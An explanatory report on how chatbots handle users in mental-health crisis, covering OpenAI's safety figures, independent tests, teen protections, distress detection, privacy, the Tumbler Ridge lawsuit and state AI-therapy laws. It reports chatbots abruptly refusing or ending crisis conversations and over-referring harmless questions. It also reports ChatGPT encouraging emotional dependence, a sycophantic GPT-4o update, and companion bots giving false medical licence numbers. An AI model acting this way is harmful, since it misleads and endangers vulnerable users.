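OpenAI measured the October 2025 update in three ways. It used recent conversations to estimate how much less often replies fell short of its guides than with the August version of GPT-5. Clinicians compared the new model's replies to difficult conversations with those of the older GPT-4o. Automated graders scored the new and previous versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area.

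| Area | Fall in substandard replies in real use | Fall in undesired replies, according to clinicians | Automated score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 39% | 27%, 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77%, 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50%, 97% |

All three methods point to an improvement, but its size is hard to judge. The figures for real use are relative, so a 65 percent reduction could mean that inadequate replies to suicidal users fell from 10 percent to 3.5 percent or from 40 percent to 14 percent. The automated graders measured how well the model followed OpenAI's guides, which it had learned in training. The clinicians were a more independent check and saw a smaller improvement, even though their baseline was an older model. They agreed with one another on 71 to 77 percent of replies, so experts often disagree about what a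 good reply looks like.

These percentages matter because so many people are involved. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that more than a billion people were using ChatGPT each week by September 2026. If the proportion has not changed, about 1.5 million people have such conversations each week.

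OpenAI also reported in October 2025 that its latest models were more than 95 percent reliable in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, where it had acknowledged a weakness when the Raines sued. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card (safety report) released with that model, describes a more demanding test in which simulated users respond to what the model writes and put pressure on it. OpenAI measured the share of replies that complied with its policies. On self-harm, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 81.6 percent. The June 2026 version of GPT-5.5 Instant reached 96.7 percent, but its August replacement, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell to 90.1 percent.

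That decline is larger than it looks, because one bad reply can matter in a long conversation. If errors occurred independently, a ten-reply conversation would contain at least one violation 29 percent of the time with the June model and 65 percent with the August one. Errors probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both figures. Real conversations would go wrong even less often, much less than these figures suggest, because OpenAI chose cases that its models found difficult.

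OpenAI called the decline statistically significant but released the model anyway, because it had seen no increase in undesirable replies in experiments with real users. Conversations with users in crisis are rare, however, so a live experiment could easily miss a change that a difficult test detects. The decision resembles the release of the agreeable GPT-4o update in 2025, although the live data then measured how much people liked the model rather than undesirable replies.

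In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported significant gains over GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations in which no single message reveals the danger. Astra was also less likely to refuse harmless requests. If these results hold in ordinary use, OpenAI has improved how the model handles hidden danger without making it refuse more harmless requests. The company has since published MentalHealthBench, a test developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts that covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) includes it among the tests for new models.

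### How Anthropic's approach compares

*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (Ni and Yang, 2025) states that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all prohibit replies that may encourage self-harm, and that all three redirect users to crisis resources. The companies describe their tests in system cards, and the tests often include long conversations and outside audits.

Ni and Yang also say that the companies' refusal protocols end the dialogue. But in OpenAI's own example, the model offers to keep talking to a terrified user, so their claim may be too simple for Anthropic as well. The clearest difference is in manner, since Aquilina and colleagues found Claude Haiku 4.5 more dismissive of users' emotions than GPT-5.5.

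### The case against refusing

Kaveladze and colleagues argue that some companies design their chatbots to avoid people in crisis, and that the "dual-use logic" behind this protects developers from liability but leaves users worse off. These chatbots will discuss how to feel less sad, but once a question sounds dangerous, they refuse or recite a hotline number. The number may do little for someone who has had a bad experience with a hotline. A teenager describing their distress for the first time may take a standard message as a sign that talking about it was a mistake.

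Ni and Yang argue that an abrupt refusal can itself harm someone. They call this "abrupt refusal secondary harm" because the safeguard causes it, not the original problem. Their main example is an anonymous user who had felt "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot until an automated safety warning interrupted the conversation, leaving the user distressed and isolated. They compare this to a therapist suddenly dropping a patient, which professional ethics forbids. The comparison fits someone who has confided in a chatbot for months better than someone who has just opened one. Ni and Yang acknowledge that they are proposing a concept to test and don't offer evidence of how often such harm occurs.

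Kaveladze and colleagues would like chatbots to behave more like "community helpers". These are teachers, religious leaders and other non-clinicians who learn to recognise the warning signs of a crisis, calm the person and connect them with suitable help. A chatbot in this role would ask the unemployed man directly whether he was thinking of killing himself and respond in proportion to his answer. It would then help him find a step he could take. If he was afraid to call a hotline, it could practise the call with him, and if he was about to lose his home, it could also look for housing assistance. It would tell him that trained people are more reliable than a chatbot, and it would recommend emergency care when necessary, even if he objected.

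This is a viewpoint article, and its authors have interests in the outcome. Seven of the 14 work or recently worked for Microsoft, which makes the chatbot Copilot, and Microsoft Research supported the article. The article proposes legal protection for developers who follow agreed guidelines on crisis support, which could benefit Microsoft directly. Two other authors work for LivingWorks, a company that trains people to prevent suicide. These interests are a reason to want evidence from researchers with less at stake, though they don't refute the argument.

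Fear of liability can't be the only thing that determines how ChatGPT answers users in crisis. The families suing OpenAI mostly object to what ChatGPT wrote while it kept talking. A refusal leaves lawyers less to quote, so a company that wanted above all to avoid lawsuits might well have ChatGPT refuse. OpenAI has instead moved towards longer support, despite dozens of suits.

### The risks of keeping someone talking

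The main objection to Kaveladze and colleagues is that a chatbot that keeps talking may become a substitute for the help it recommends. They acknowledge this, warning that an engaging, human-like manner could lead vulnerable people to rely on the chatbot too much. The Raines allege that something like this happened to Adam, despite the many referrals OpenAI counted.

A chatbot can also miss an emergency. It can't see the user or send help, and if he stops writing, it has no way to detect whether he has fallen asleep or is in danger. A user who feels slightly better after a conversation could also put off calling for help he needs. Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that rates media and technology for families, advised teenagers in 2025 not to use ChatGPT for emotional support, because it doesn't always recognise risk and becomes less safe in long conversations.

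Ni and Yang's alternative to refusal shows how hard it is to write a caring reply that doesn't also encourage attachment. They recommend that a chatbot explain its limits before any crisis, acknowledge the user's feelings, give its reason for stopping and offer at least two safe options. This seems sensible, but their sample wording also includes taking a step "within what's safe for both of us", as though the chatbot could be in danger, and ends with the chatbot looking forward to the user's return. A developer who wanted longer sessions on a companion app could use the same lines.

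Role-play poses another problem. Kaveladze and colleagues imagine a young person whose chatbot has spent months playing a zany alien friend. If the chatbot suddenly becomes a sober adviser, the change may feel like a rejection, but discussing suicide in character as the alien would be just as bad. They propose working out such cases with users and clinicians. They limit their argument to adults and older adolescents, and say younger children need stricter safeguards.

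The best default for adults seems to be to keep talking and include a referral, as long as the conversation continues to lead the user towards another person. For the unemployed man, this could mean an hour of conversation that ends with him calling his brother. If he returned every night for a month and never called anyone, repeating the same reply would no longer be enough.

### What independent tests have found

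In November 2025, Common Sense Media (2025) and a Stanford laboratory published a test in which experts posing as teenagers sent thousands of messages to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. The chatbots had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but they often failed to recognise other conditions that affect young people. In longer conversations, "performance degraded dramatically", according to the assessment as quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Fundamentally Unsafe*.

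A much larger test came from Transluce, an independent AI research organisation, in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in crisis and 77 model versions released between May 2024 and July 2026. The conversations averaged about 20 messages, so they also tested whether safeguards last as a conversation continues. OpenAI and Anthropic made the simulations more realistic by supplying anonymised information about how real people discuss mental health with their chatbots. Newer models responded much better when the crisis was obvious, but they still sometimes struggled with fiction and role-play about suicide. Such requests may come from a novelist with good reason to write the scene or from a suicidal person who finds it easier to give the feeling to a character, and the same response won't suit both.

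Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI models, reported less encouraging results in October from DistressBench, its study of leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026), in 35 percent of the test conversations the models recognised that the user was in distress but did not refer them to a hotline or similar help. The problem was worst in conversations with several turns, where the models offered sympathy but no practical next step. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports broadly the same findings.

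These results are compatible, because a model can improve greatly with users who state a plan and still fail to mention a hotline to someone who is getting worse more slowly. They also suggest that the typical failure of a leading chatbot in 2026 is a warm reply with no referral, rather than the cold refusal that Kaveladze and colleagues describe. But the tests look for missing referrals, and the published results include little data on how often a chatbot abruptly ends a conversation. Refusal may still be a serious problem for the people who encounter it.

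### ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched a set of protections for ChatGPT users aged 13 to 17. They apply when a user gives an age in that range or the company's system estimates that the user is under 18. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI promises stricter handling of self-harm and eating disorders, reminders to take breaks and frequent signs that the user is talking to an AI. ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Parents who link their account to their child's can receive alerts.

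Seven weeks later, Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safer. The institute had tested teenagers' accounts in July and early August, and repeated the messages after the launch. Three psychiatrists decided beforehand that 201 of its 390 mental health messages should receive a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a doctor. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* gives the following results for those 201 messages, which testers sent from accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

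| What ChatGPT's reply included | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific type of medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The institute's most important finding is that more than one in four replies after the launch contained no crisis resource. This doesn't show that the launch made things much worse, because the share of replies with a resource fell only from 77 to 74 percent, a difference of about six messages that could easily be chance. Hotline referrals fell more, mainly in certain subjects. The share of replies with a hotline fell from 63 to 3 percent for depression and from 88 to 77 percent for suicide and self-harm, although the share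 of suicide and self-harm replies with any resource stayed at 88 percent. For substance use, the share with a hotline rose from 4 to 58 percent.

ChatGPT also offered crisis resources that the psychiatrists considered unnecessary in 27 of 30 messages about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. A teenager who sees a referral after every question about concentrating on homework may not read it in a crisis.

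The institute's clinicians judged much of ChatGPT's advice sound and some of it better than before. For example, ChatGPT refused to help a 13-year-old with an eating disorder hide her behaviour from her mother, and it repeatedly told her to see a doctor. Replies were also about half as long as before, which should help someone in distress, but their reading level had risen from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade.

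Perhaps the most revealing change is the drop in questions. Before the launch, almost every reply to the 201 messages contained at least one question, often a check on immediate danger, such as whether the teenager felt faint. Afterwards, only 13 percent did. Ending a reply with a question often keeps people chatting, so OpenAI may have removed these questions to reduce reliance. But a doctor needs to ask questions to judge how urgent a case is. ChatGPT now rarely asked whether a teenager was safe, but it still invited users to continue the conversation. In one test, a teenager described coincidences that seemed to carry a personal meaning, a possible sign of psychosis, and ChatGPT replied that they could "keep talking with me about what you're noticing".

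ChatGPT also continued to sound like a friend. Both before and after the launch, when a tester wrote that their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it answered, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult when the danger came from another person, but rarely when the concern was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT.

### How far to trust the rating

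OpenAI disputes the findings and says the tests did not reflect how its safeguards for teenagers work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). The Youth AI Safety Institute sent OpenAI a draft and made some corrections, but it didn't calculate how consistently its testers scored the replies. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* also discloses that the institute receives money from industry, including makers of some products it rates.

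Another weakness of the comparison before and after the launch, which the institute acknowledges, is that the underlying model may have changed. OpenAI did replace ChatGPT's main models on 6 August, during the earlier round of tests, and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, during the later one. GPT-5.6 Sol, which arrived in August, did worse than its predecessor in OpenAI's own simulations of self-harm. Some of the decline that the institute attributes to the teen version may therefore have come from the new model.

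OpenAI's scores look much better than the institute's partly because the two tests measure different things. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.7 percent on difficult self-harm conversations with users under 18 in OpenAI's test, which checks whether a reply breaks the company's rules. The institute found a crisis resource in 88 percent of replies about suicide and self-harm. A kind reply that breaks no rules but never mentions anyone who could help might pass OpenAI's test but would fail the institute's. Parents who see only OpenAI's figure could easily mistake it for a measure of how often ChatGPT would direct their child to help.

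### What happens to users afterwards

No study appears to have compared what happens to people after a refusal, a referral, continued support or a safety plan. OpenAI, Scale AI, Transluce and the Youth AI Safety Institute all judged the chatbots' replies. Ni and Yang rely on theory and users' accounts. Kaveladze and colleagues cite a survey in which most adults who had used a chatbot during a crisis wanted as much help as possible, including referrals. These preferences don't show which reply makes users safer, and people who found a chatbot useless in a crisis may have been less likely to take part.

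The wider research has the same gap. SmarterArticles describes an August 2026 review in *npj Digital Medicine* of 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots. The review identified 22 types of harm but found that it remains unclear how problems such as sycophancy affect users.

A company could answer part of the question with a randomised trial, since OpenAI already tests different versions of ChatGPT on real users. The trial could compare giving a hotline number alone with giving the number plus an offer to practise the call. Researchers would record how many people contacted the hotline and ask those who had agreed to take part how they felt a day and a month later. They would also need to check whether users had become more dependent on the chatbot. Deaths would be harder to study, because someone would have to link accounts to death records. Both groups would get a referral, so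 the trial would avoid the ethical problem of withholding help from one of them, and nobody yet knows which reply gets more people to call.

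## Detecting distress: alerts, errors and the privacy of what users confide

A chatbot can direct a suicidal user to help only if something in the conversation reveals the danger. By late 2026, OpenAI could also respond outside the chat by showing the conversation to a human reviewer, alerting a parent or a friend, or, in rare cases, contacting the police. Any of these steps could save someone who has told nobody else. But they all depend on software that scans intimate conversations and raises many false alarms. Advertisers, employers and lawyers could also use what it finds for their own purposes.

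### How a company infers distress and age

Providers usually detect distress with a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories. It scores a message or conversation, and the company decides how high the score must be to trigger a response. "I can't do this any more" might come from a student stuck on calculus or from a man who has lost his job. Raising the threshold flags fewer students but makes the system more likely to miss the man. According to figures from lawyers for Adam Raine's parents, only 23 of the 377 flags on his messages would have remained at a threshold of 90 percent confidence.

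Explicit statements are much easier to detect than a condition the user never mentions. When Sehgal and colleagues tried to identify depressed people from the language of their chats, they did only slightly better than chance.

OpenAI also estimates users' ages. Its system uses the age a user gives, how long the account has existed, the times of day it is active and how usage changes over time. When the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the protections for teenagers. If the system misclassifies an adult as a teenager, the adult can get the adult version back by submitting a selfie, which means giving up more personal data. A 15-year-old misclassified as an adult does not get the stricter rules on self-harm and eating disorders.

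### How many users show signs of distress

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated what percentage of ChatGPT users show each of three kinds of warning sign in a given week. The last column multiplies these percentages by a billion weekly users, roughly the number ChatGPT had by September 2026.

| Warning sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.5 million |
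| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 700,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.5 million |

One person can show several signs, so adding the rows would count some people twice. The figure for suicidal users covers only explicit signs, whereas the figure for messages also includes hints. OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods improved, but it does not seem to have published newer ones. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) still used them in September 2026.

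### Why most alarms are false

Users in danger are rare, as romance scams are, so a detector for either can raise many false alarms for each real case. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. Suppose 1,500 of 1,000,000 users (0.15 percent) are at risk, and a detector catches 95 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would correctly flag 1,425 people and wrongly flag 9,985.

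| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,425 | 9,985 | 11,410 |
| Not flagged | 75 | 988,515 | 988,590 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only about one flag in eight is correct, even though the detector wrongly flags just 1 percent of the people who are safe. These error rates are invented, and OpenAI's real ones may be better or worse. The example also shows why prevalence is hard to measure, since counting the flags would give an estimate of 1.14 percent of users at risk, more than seven times the true share.

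Whether one correct flag in eight is good enough depends on what happens next. If ChatGPT only becomes gentler and mentions a hotline, the 9,985 people flagged by mistake lose very little, though a novelist may find the reply irritating. If each flag sent police to someone's home, they would visit 9,985 people who were in no danger. With seven false alarms for every correct one, each justified visit would have to do at least seven times as much good as a mistaken visit does harm. That standard is hard to meet because a visit can frighten or humiliate people, and someone who really is suicidal may learn never to mention it again.

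Human review makes alerts more accurate. If reviewers confirmed 90 percent of the correct flags and wrongly upheld 5 percent of the false ones, they would send about 1,780 alerts, roughly seven in ten of them correct. That accuracy might justify texting a user's friend, but if every alert sent police instead, about 500 visits per million users would be mistaken.

It would also take an enormous staff. With a billion users, the same detector would flag 11.4 million people a week. At ten minutes each, checking them would take about 47,500 full-time reviewers. OpenAI describes its team as small, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material. The company presumably sends only the most alarming conversations to human reviewers, which reduces false alarms but leaves more at-risk users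 without a human check.

### From a gentler reply to a phone call

The mildest responses stay inside the chat. ChatGPT, for example, routes distressing messages to reasoning models, which OpenAI chose because they apply its safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Anthropic has described a classifier for Claude that looks for signs of suicide risk and displays a banner with helplines. These measures can tolerate many errors because they don't alert anyone outside the conversation.

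OpenAI's alerts to other people began in September 2025 with the parents of teenagers, whom it may notify when reviewers see signs of acute distress. In October 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that the promised alerts had failed. A missing alert may be worse than having no alert feature if a parent takes silence as a sign that all is well.

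Adults can now choose someone to receive an alert. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains how this works:

1. The user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If the software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
3. Trained reviewers examine the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour.
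4. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up and suggesting that they check in. It contains no quotations from the chat.

This seems a sensible design for a detector that is often wrong. A false alarm means one awkward phone call for a friend, and the user has agreed to that risk. OpenAI says on its help page that there is no review or alert unless the user gets the notice in step 2, so users don't have to wonder whether ChatGPT is about to contact their friend. The contact also learns much less than a transcript would show, although even a short message could be dangerous if the user had chosen a controlling partner as the contact.

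The main weakness is that people have to set up a contact in advance. The unemployed man who opens ChatGPT at two in the morning cannot get a friend to accept an invitation in time, and NPR points out that someone in crisis may struggle with the setup at all. Those who most need a contact may also be the least willing to name one. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told the chatbot, but not her therapist, parents or best friend, about her suicidal thoughts. An alert might have reached people who loved her and had no idea how ill she was. But she might have confided in ChatGPT because it would not tell them, in which case a compulsory alert would have kept her from confiding in it either.

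Calling the police is the most drastic option. In August 2025, OpenAI said it might refer a case to them if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It did not refer adults who threatened only themselves, to respect their privacy. A month later, Altman said that for teenagers the company would try to reach the parents, and would contact the authorities if it could not reach them and harm was imminent.

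### British Columbia's case against OpenAI

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then killed six people at her former school before killing herself. In June 2025, OpenAI's safety team had flagged her conversations about gun violence. Fortune (2026) reports that the company considered alerting the police but did not. The company closed her account, but she opened another.

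British Columbia sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a federal court in San Francisco on 21 September. The province alleges that reviewers recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leaders refused, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026). "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy," the province says in its complaint. *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) attributes the account of the leaders' refusal to whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*. The province wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

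Families and survivors have brought their own suits. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that these include 30 complaints filed on 2 September, which accuse executives of putting the company's image before public safety. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the private claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. Altman apologised in April for not going to the police, according to Narcity's *Tumbler Ridge families sue Altman and OpenAI*. An apology does not establish a legal duty, and no court has tested the allegations. Law360 reports that OpenAI denies it had any duty to warn in the Florida State University case.

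Lee (2026), in *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*, says the province's legal theory is new and faces real obstacles. The closest precedent concerns therapists. In 1969, a patient told a psychologist at the University of California that he meant to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist informed the campus police, who briefly detained the patient. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the patient killed her two months later. In 1976, California's highest court ruled that a therapist who recognises, or should recognise, a serious danger to another person must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The duty now applies in California when a patient has made a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim, and a therapist can meet it by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. Some other states permit but do not require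 a warning.

The comparison partly supports OpenAI. A therapist knows the patient, can ask follow-up questions and is responsible for perhaps a few dozen people. ChatGPT has a billion users, many of whom write violent fiction, play violent games or make tasteless jokes. If one user in a million were planning a massacre, the detector from the earlier example would raise about 10,000 false alarms for each planner it caught. A duty to report every flag would overwhelm the police and expose thousands of harmless people to investigation.

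But the province's case concerns an account that OpenAI's employees had already examined, so the high number of automatic false alarms is much less relevant. The important number is how many other accounts reviewers found equally alarming without any violence following. A phone call about each would have been easy to justify if there were three, but if there were 3,000, the Tumbler Ridge account may stand out only in hindsight. The court should ask OpenAI for this number, which the company could work out from its own records.

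The content of the chats matters just as much. The province's announcement refers to "threats made on its platform" (Government of British Columbia, 2026), and one family alleges that OpenAI knew the attacker was planning a mass killing. A stated plan to attack a particular school would come close to the situation that triggers a therapist's duty, but general talk about guns probably would not, especially eight months before the attack.

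A call also might not have helped. In Tarasoff's case, the police received a warning and released the man anyway. Still, if OpenAI believed the danger was real, closing the account was a weak alternative. It took away one tool without alerting anyone who could intervene, and it didn't keep her off ChatGPT.

A broad duty to report could also discourage people from confiding. In a 2014 comparison of US states, the economist Griffin Edwards estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn of dangerous patients increased homicides by about 5 percent, possibly because patients stopped confiding or therapists avoided treating them. One study can't settle the matter, and a chatbot is not a therapist, but the risk of silencing people applies to both. It seems best to require a company to tell the police only when trained reviewers conclude that a user has made a credible threat to kill someone. The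 company should not have to report people for dark thoughts, and suicidal users generally need a different response from violent ones.

### Other uses for the same information

A company that can tell when a user is desperate can offer them a hotline number or an expensive loan. When OpenAI announced advertising in ChatGPT in January 2026, it promised not to show ads near conversations about health or mental health and to keep conversations private from advertisers. OpenAI needs a classifier that recognises those conversations to keep the first promise, and the same classifier could pick them out for advertisers if the policy changed.

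An American case shows that this concern is realistic. In March 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, accused the online counselling company BetterHelp of sharing clients' email addresses and answers to health questions with Facebook, Snapchat and other companies after promising to keep such data private. According to the FTC, BetterHelp used the fact that people had been in therapy to have Facebook show its ads to similar people. The clients had answered questions about their mental health to find a therapist, not to improve Facebook's targeting, though some of the people who saw the ads may have needed counselling and been glad to see them. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million without admitting wrongdoing, and the FTC's order bans it from sharing health data for advertising.

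Sharing what people confide can cause problems even when their names are removed. Crisis Text Line, a US non-profit that counsels people by text message, shared anonymised data from its conversations with Loris, a company it had founded to sell customer-service software. Data from counselling suicidal teenagers could thus help businesses calm angry customers. Crisis Text Line ended the arrangement in January 2022 after public criticism. No evidence emerged that Loris had identified anyone, but people who text a crisis line are in no position to weigh up a data-sharing agreement.

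Employers also have an interest in detecting distress. The American company Aware sold large employers software that analyses workplace chat messages, including the mood of different groups of staff. A manager who saw morale fall could reduce an unreasonable workload, or find out which team was likely to complain. Business versions of ChatGPT can also let an employer's administrators obtain conversation logs for legal and security purposes, so an employee who asks about panic attacks on a work account may leave a record that the company can read. The existence of these tools does not show that employers commonly use them to search for distressed staff.

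Courts can demand conversations as well. A conversation with a therapist is usually privileged, so a court generally cannot force its disclosure, but Altman acknowledged in July 2025 that conversations with ChatGPT have no such protection. OpenAI refused to give the Tumbler Ridge attacker's chats to British Columbia's government. In December 2026, a federal judge in the Tumbler Ridge litigation rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep the chats confidential and ordered their release with most redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). The public has a strong interest in knowing what OpenAI's reviewers saw, but courts could use the same power to expose a woman's conversations about her depression in a custody dispute.

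### Limits on keeping and using conversations

Deleting data early protects users most reliably, since a company can't sell, leak or hand over what it no longer has. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days. But in May 2025, a court hearing a copyright suit by the *New York Times* ordered the company to preserve chats it would otherwise have erased, including those users had deleted. The order applied to new conversations until late September, so people who deleted chats about their suicidal thoughts that summer could not count on OpenAI to erase them.

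Early deletion also weakens safeguards. ChatGPT's safety summaries use earlier conversations to detect danger that builds slowly, and without old chats the Raines would have had little evidence of what ChatGPT told their son. Companies could keep less without giving up either benefit. A short note that a user mentioned suicide last week may be enough for the next conversation, and it exposes much less than the full transcript. Users or their families could keep their own copies if the company makes chats easy to download.

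Limits on how companies use signs of distress would burden honest users even less. A rule could allow a company to use these signs for the user's safety but forbid it to sell them or use them for advertising, pricing or employment decisions. The man who has lost his job would still get the hotline number, but the company could not tell a lender that he was desperate. The FTC's order against BetterHelp partly takes this approach, but it binds only that company. The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, covers doctors, insurers and their contractors, and generally does not cover what someone tells a general-purpose chatbot.

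Since February 2025, the EU has banned AI systems that infer emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidance limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or the rhythm of someone's typing. That leaves out software that infers despair from words alone, although general data-protection law still applies.

Rules on use are harder to enforce than deletion, because outsiders can rarely see how a company uses distress scores internally. They can also fail when the company changes hands, as the dispute over Character.AI's chat histories showed. Regulators would need the power to inspect how the scores are used, and any buyer would have to be bound by the original company's promises. For now, users are safest assuming that someone else may one day read their chatbot conversations, which is bad for people who need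 to speak freely.

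## Illinois bans AI therapy while the FDA considers how to approve it

Since August 2025, Illinois has allowed only licensed people to provide therapy, which bars chatbots from acting as therapists. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, judges products one at a time, and as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have authorised any generative AI product for a mental health condition. Both approaches depend heavily on what a company says its product is for, so a company can often avoid them by describing its chatbot as something else, even if people use it as a therapist. Laws such as California's are meant to close this gap by regulating how chatbots behave.

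### What the Illinois law forbids

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* prohibits any person or company from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public in Illinois, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act defines therapy broadly to include services to "diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health".

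Psychologists, social workers, counsellors and other licensed professionals may still use AI for office work such as scheduling and billing. They may also use it to keep therapy notes or find services for a client, as long as they take full responsibility for its output. If the AI works from a recorded or transcribed session, the client must first receive a written explanation and consent to the AI's use. Accepting an app's general terms of use does not count as consent.

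A licensed professional may not let AI do any of the following:

- make therapeutic decisions on its own;
- communicate therapeutically with clients;
- write recommendations or treatment plans that the professional has not reviewed and approved;
- detect emotions or mental states.

Therapeutic communication includes offering empathy or reassurance to a client in distress. An Illinois psychologist therefore could not use a chatbot in the way Michael Heinz suggests for Therabot, to guide patients through exercises between appointments. The ban on detecting mental states also seems to rule out a crisis detector like Therabot's, even if it only warned the psychologist. Reading every message would not make either use legal. (The Act's list of licensed professionals leaves out physicians, so these limits may not apply to a psychiatrist.)

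The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing, with the amount based partly on how much harm resulted. The Act doesn't give patients a right to sue.

### Chatbots that never claim to offer therapy

The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy. The peer support exemption would not help a chatbot company, because the Act limits it to people who have had mental illness or addiction. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot would more likely rely on the self-help exemption, or argue that it sells a general assistant rather than a therapy service.

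That argument would probably succeed, but the text leaves room for doubt. A book of breathing exercises is clearly self-help material, but a chatbot that discusses a woman's panic attacks with her every night is harder to classify. The Act also forbids providing therapy, not only advertising it, so the department could argue that ChatGPT provides a service that improves people's mental health. On that reading, the law would forbid almost any chatbot from comforting anyone in Illinois. The legislature more likely meant to cover products offered as therapy.

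### How other states have drawn the line

*State laws on AI therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), an app maker's survey of the statutes, lists six states with laws aimed at AI therapy or mental health chatbots. Four of them show how the rules differ.

| State | Main rule | Penalty per violation |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Only a licensed professional may provide therapy | Up to $10,000 |
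| Nevada | A company may not present its AI as a therapist or program it specifically to provide mental health care | Up to $15,000 |
| Tennessee | Nobody may advertise an AI as a qualified mental health professional | $5,000 |
| Utah | Mental health chatbots are legal but must disclose that they are AI, and companies may not sell what users type | Up to $2,500 |

In June 2026, Rhode Island copied the structure of the Illinois law almost word for word, and Vermont passed its own version. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) also lists Colorado and Maine, but not Utah, which regulates these chatbots without banning them.

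California came close to joining them, but the governor vetoed the state's AI therapy bill, as Moen notes. Senate Bill 903 would have required a licensed professional to validate AI-generated advice (So, 2026, *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots*). The bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, wanted AI to support clinicians but not to practise psychotherapy (Ibarra, 2026, *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice*).

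Six months after President Trump warned states not to regulate AI, Illinois and some other states were increasingly doing so, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026).

### Is the ban a good idea?

The best argument for the Illinois law is that patients can't easily judge the quality of therapy, especially when they are ill. A licence shows that a therapist has training and could lose their livelihood for serious misconduct. Mario Treto, who heads the department that enforces the law, said that people deserve care from "real, qualified professionals" (Open Minds, *Illinois Enacts Law Prohibiting AI Therapy*). The earlier cases give him some support, since Tessa gave dieting advice after its supplier changed the software and the Therabot trial relied on staff to correct bad replies.

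Some chatbots also give false medical credentials. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) describes a test in which characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI all gave a reporter a false Pennsylvania medical licence number when prompted. The reporter chose a ready-made character or, where necessary, wrote a description that would produce a doctor. The test therefore doesn't show how often these chatbots make such claims to users who aren't looking for a doctor.

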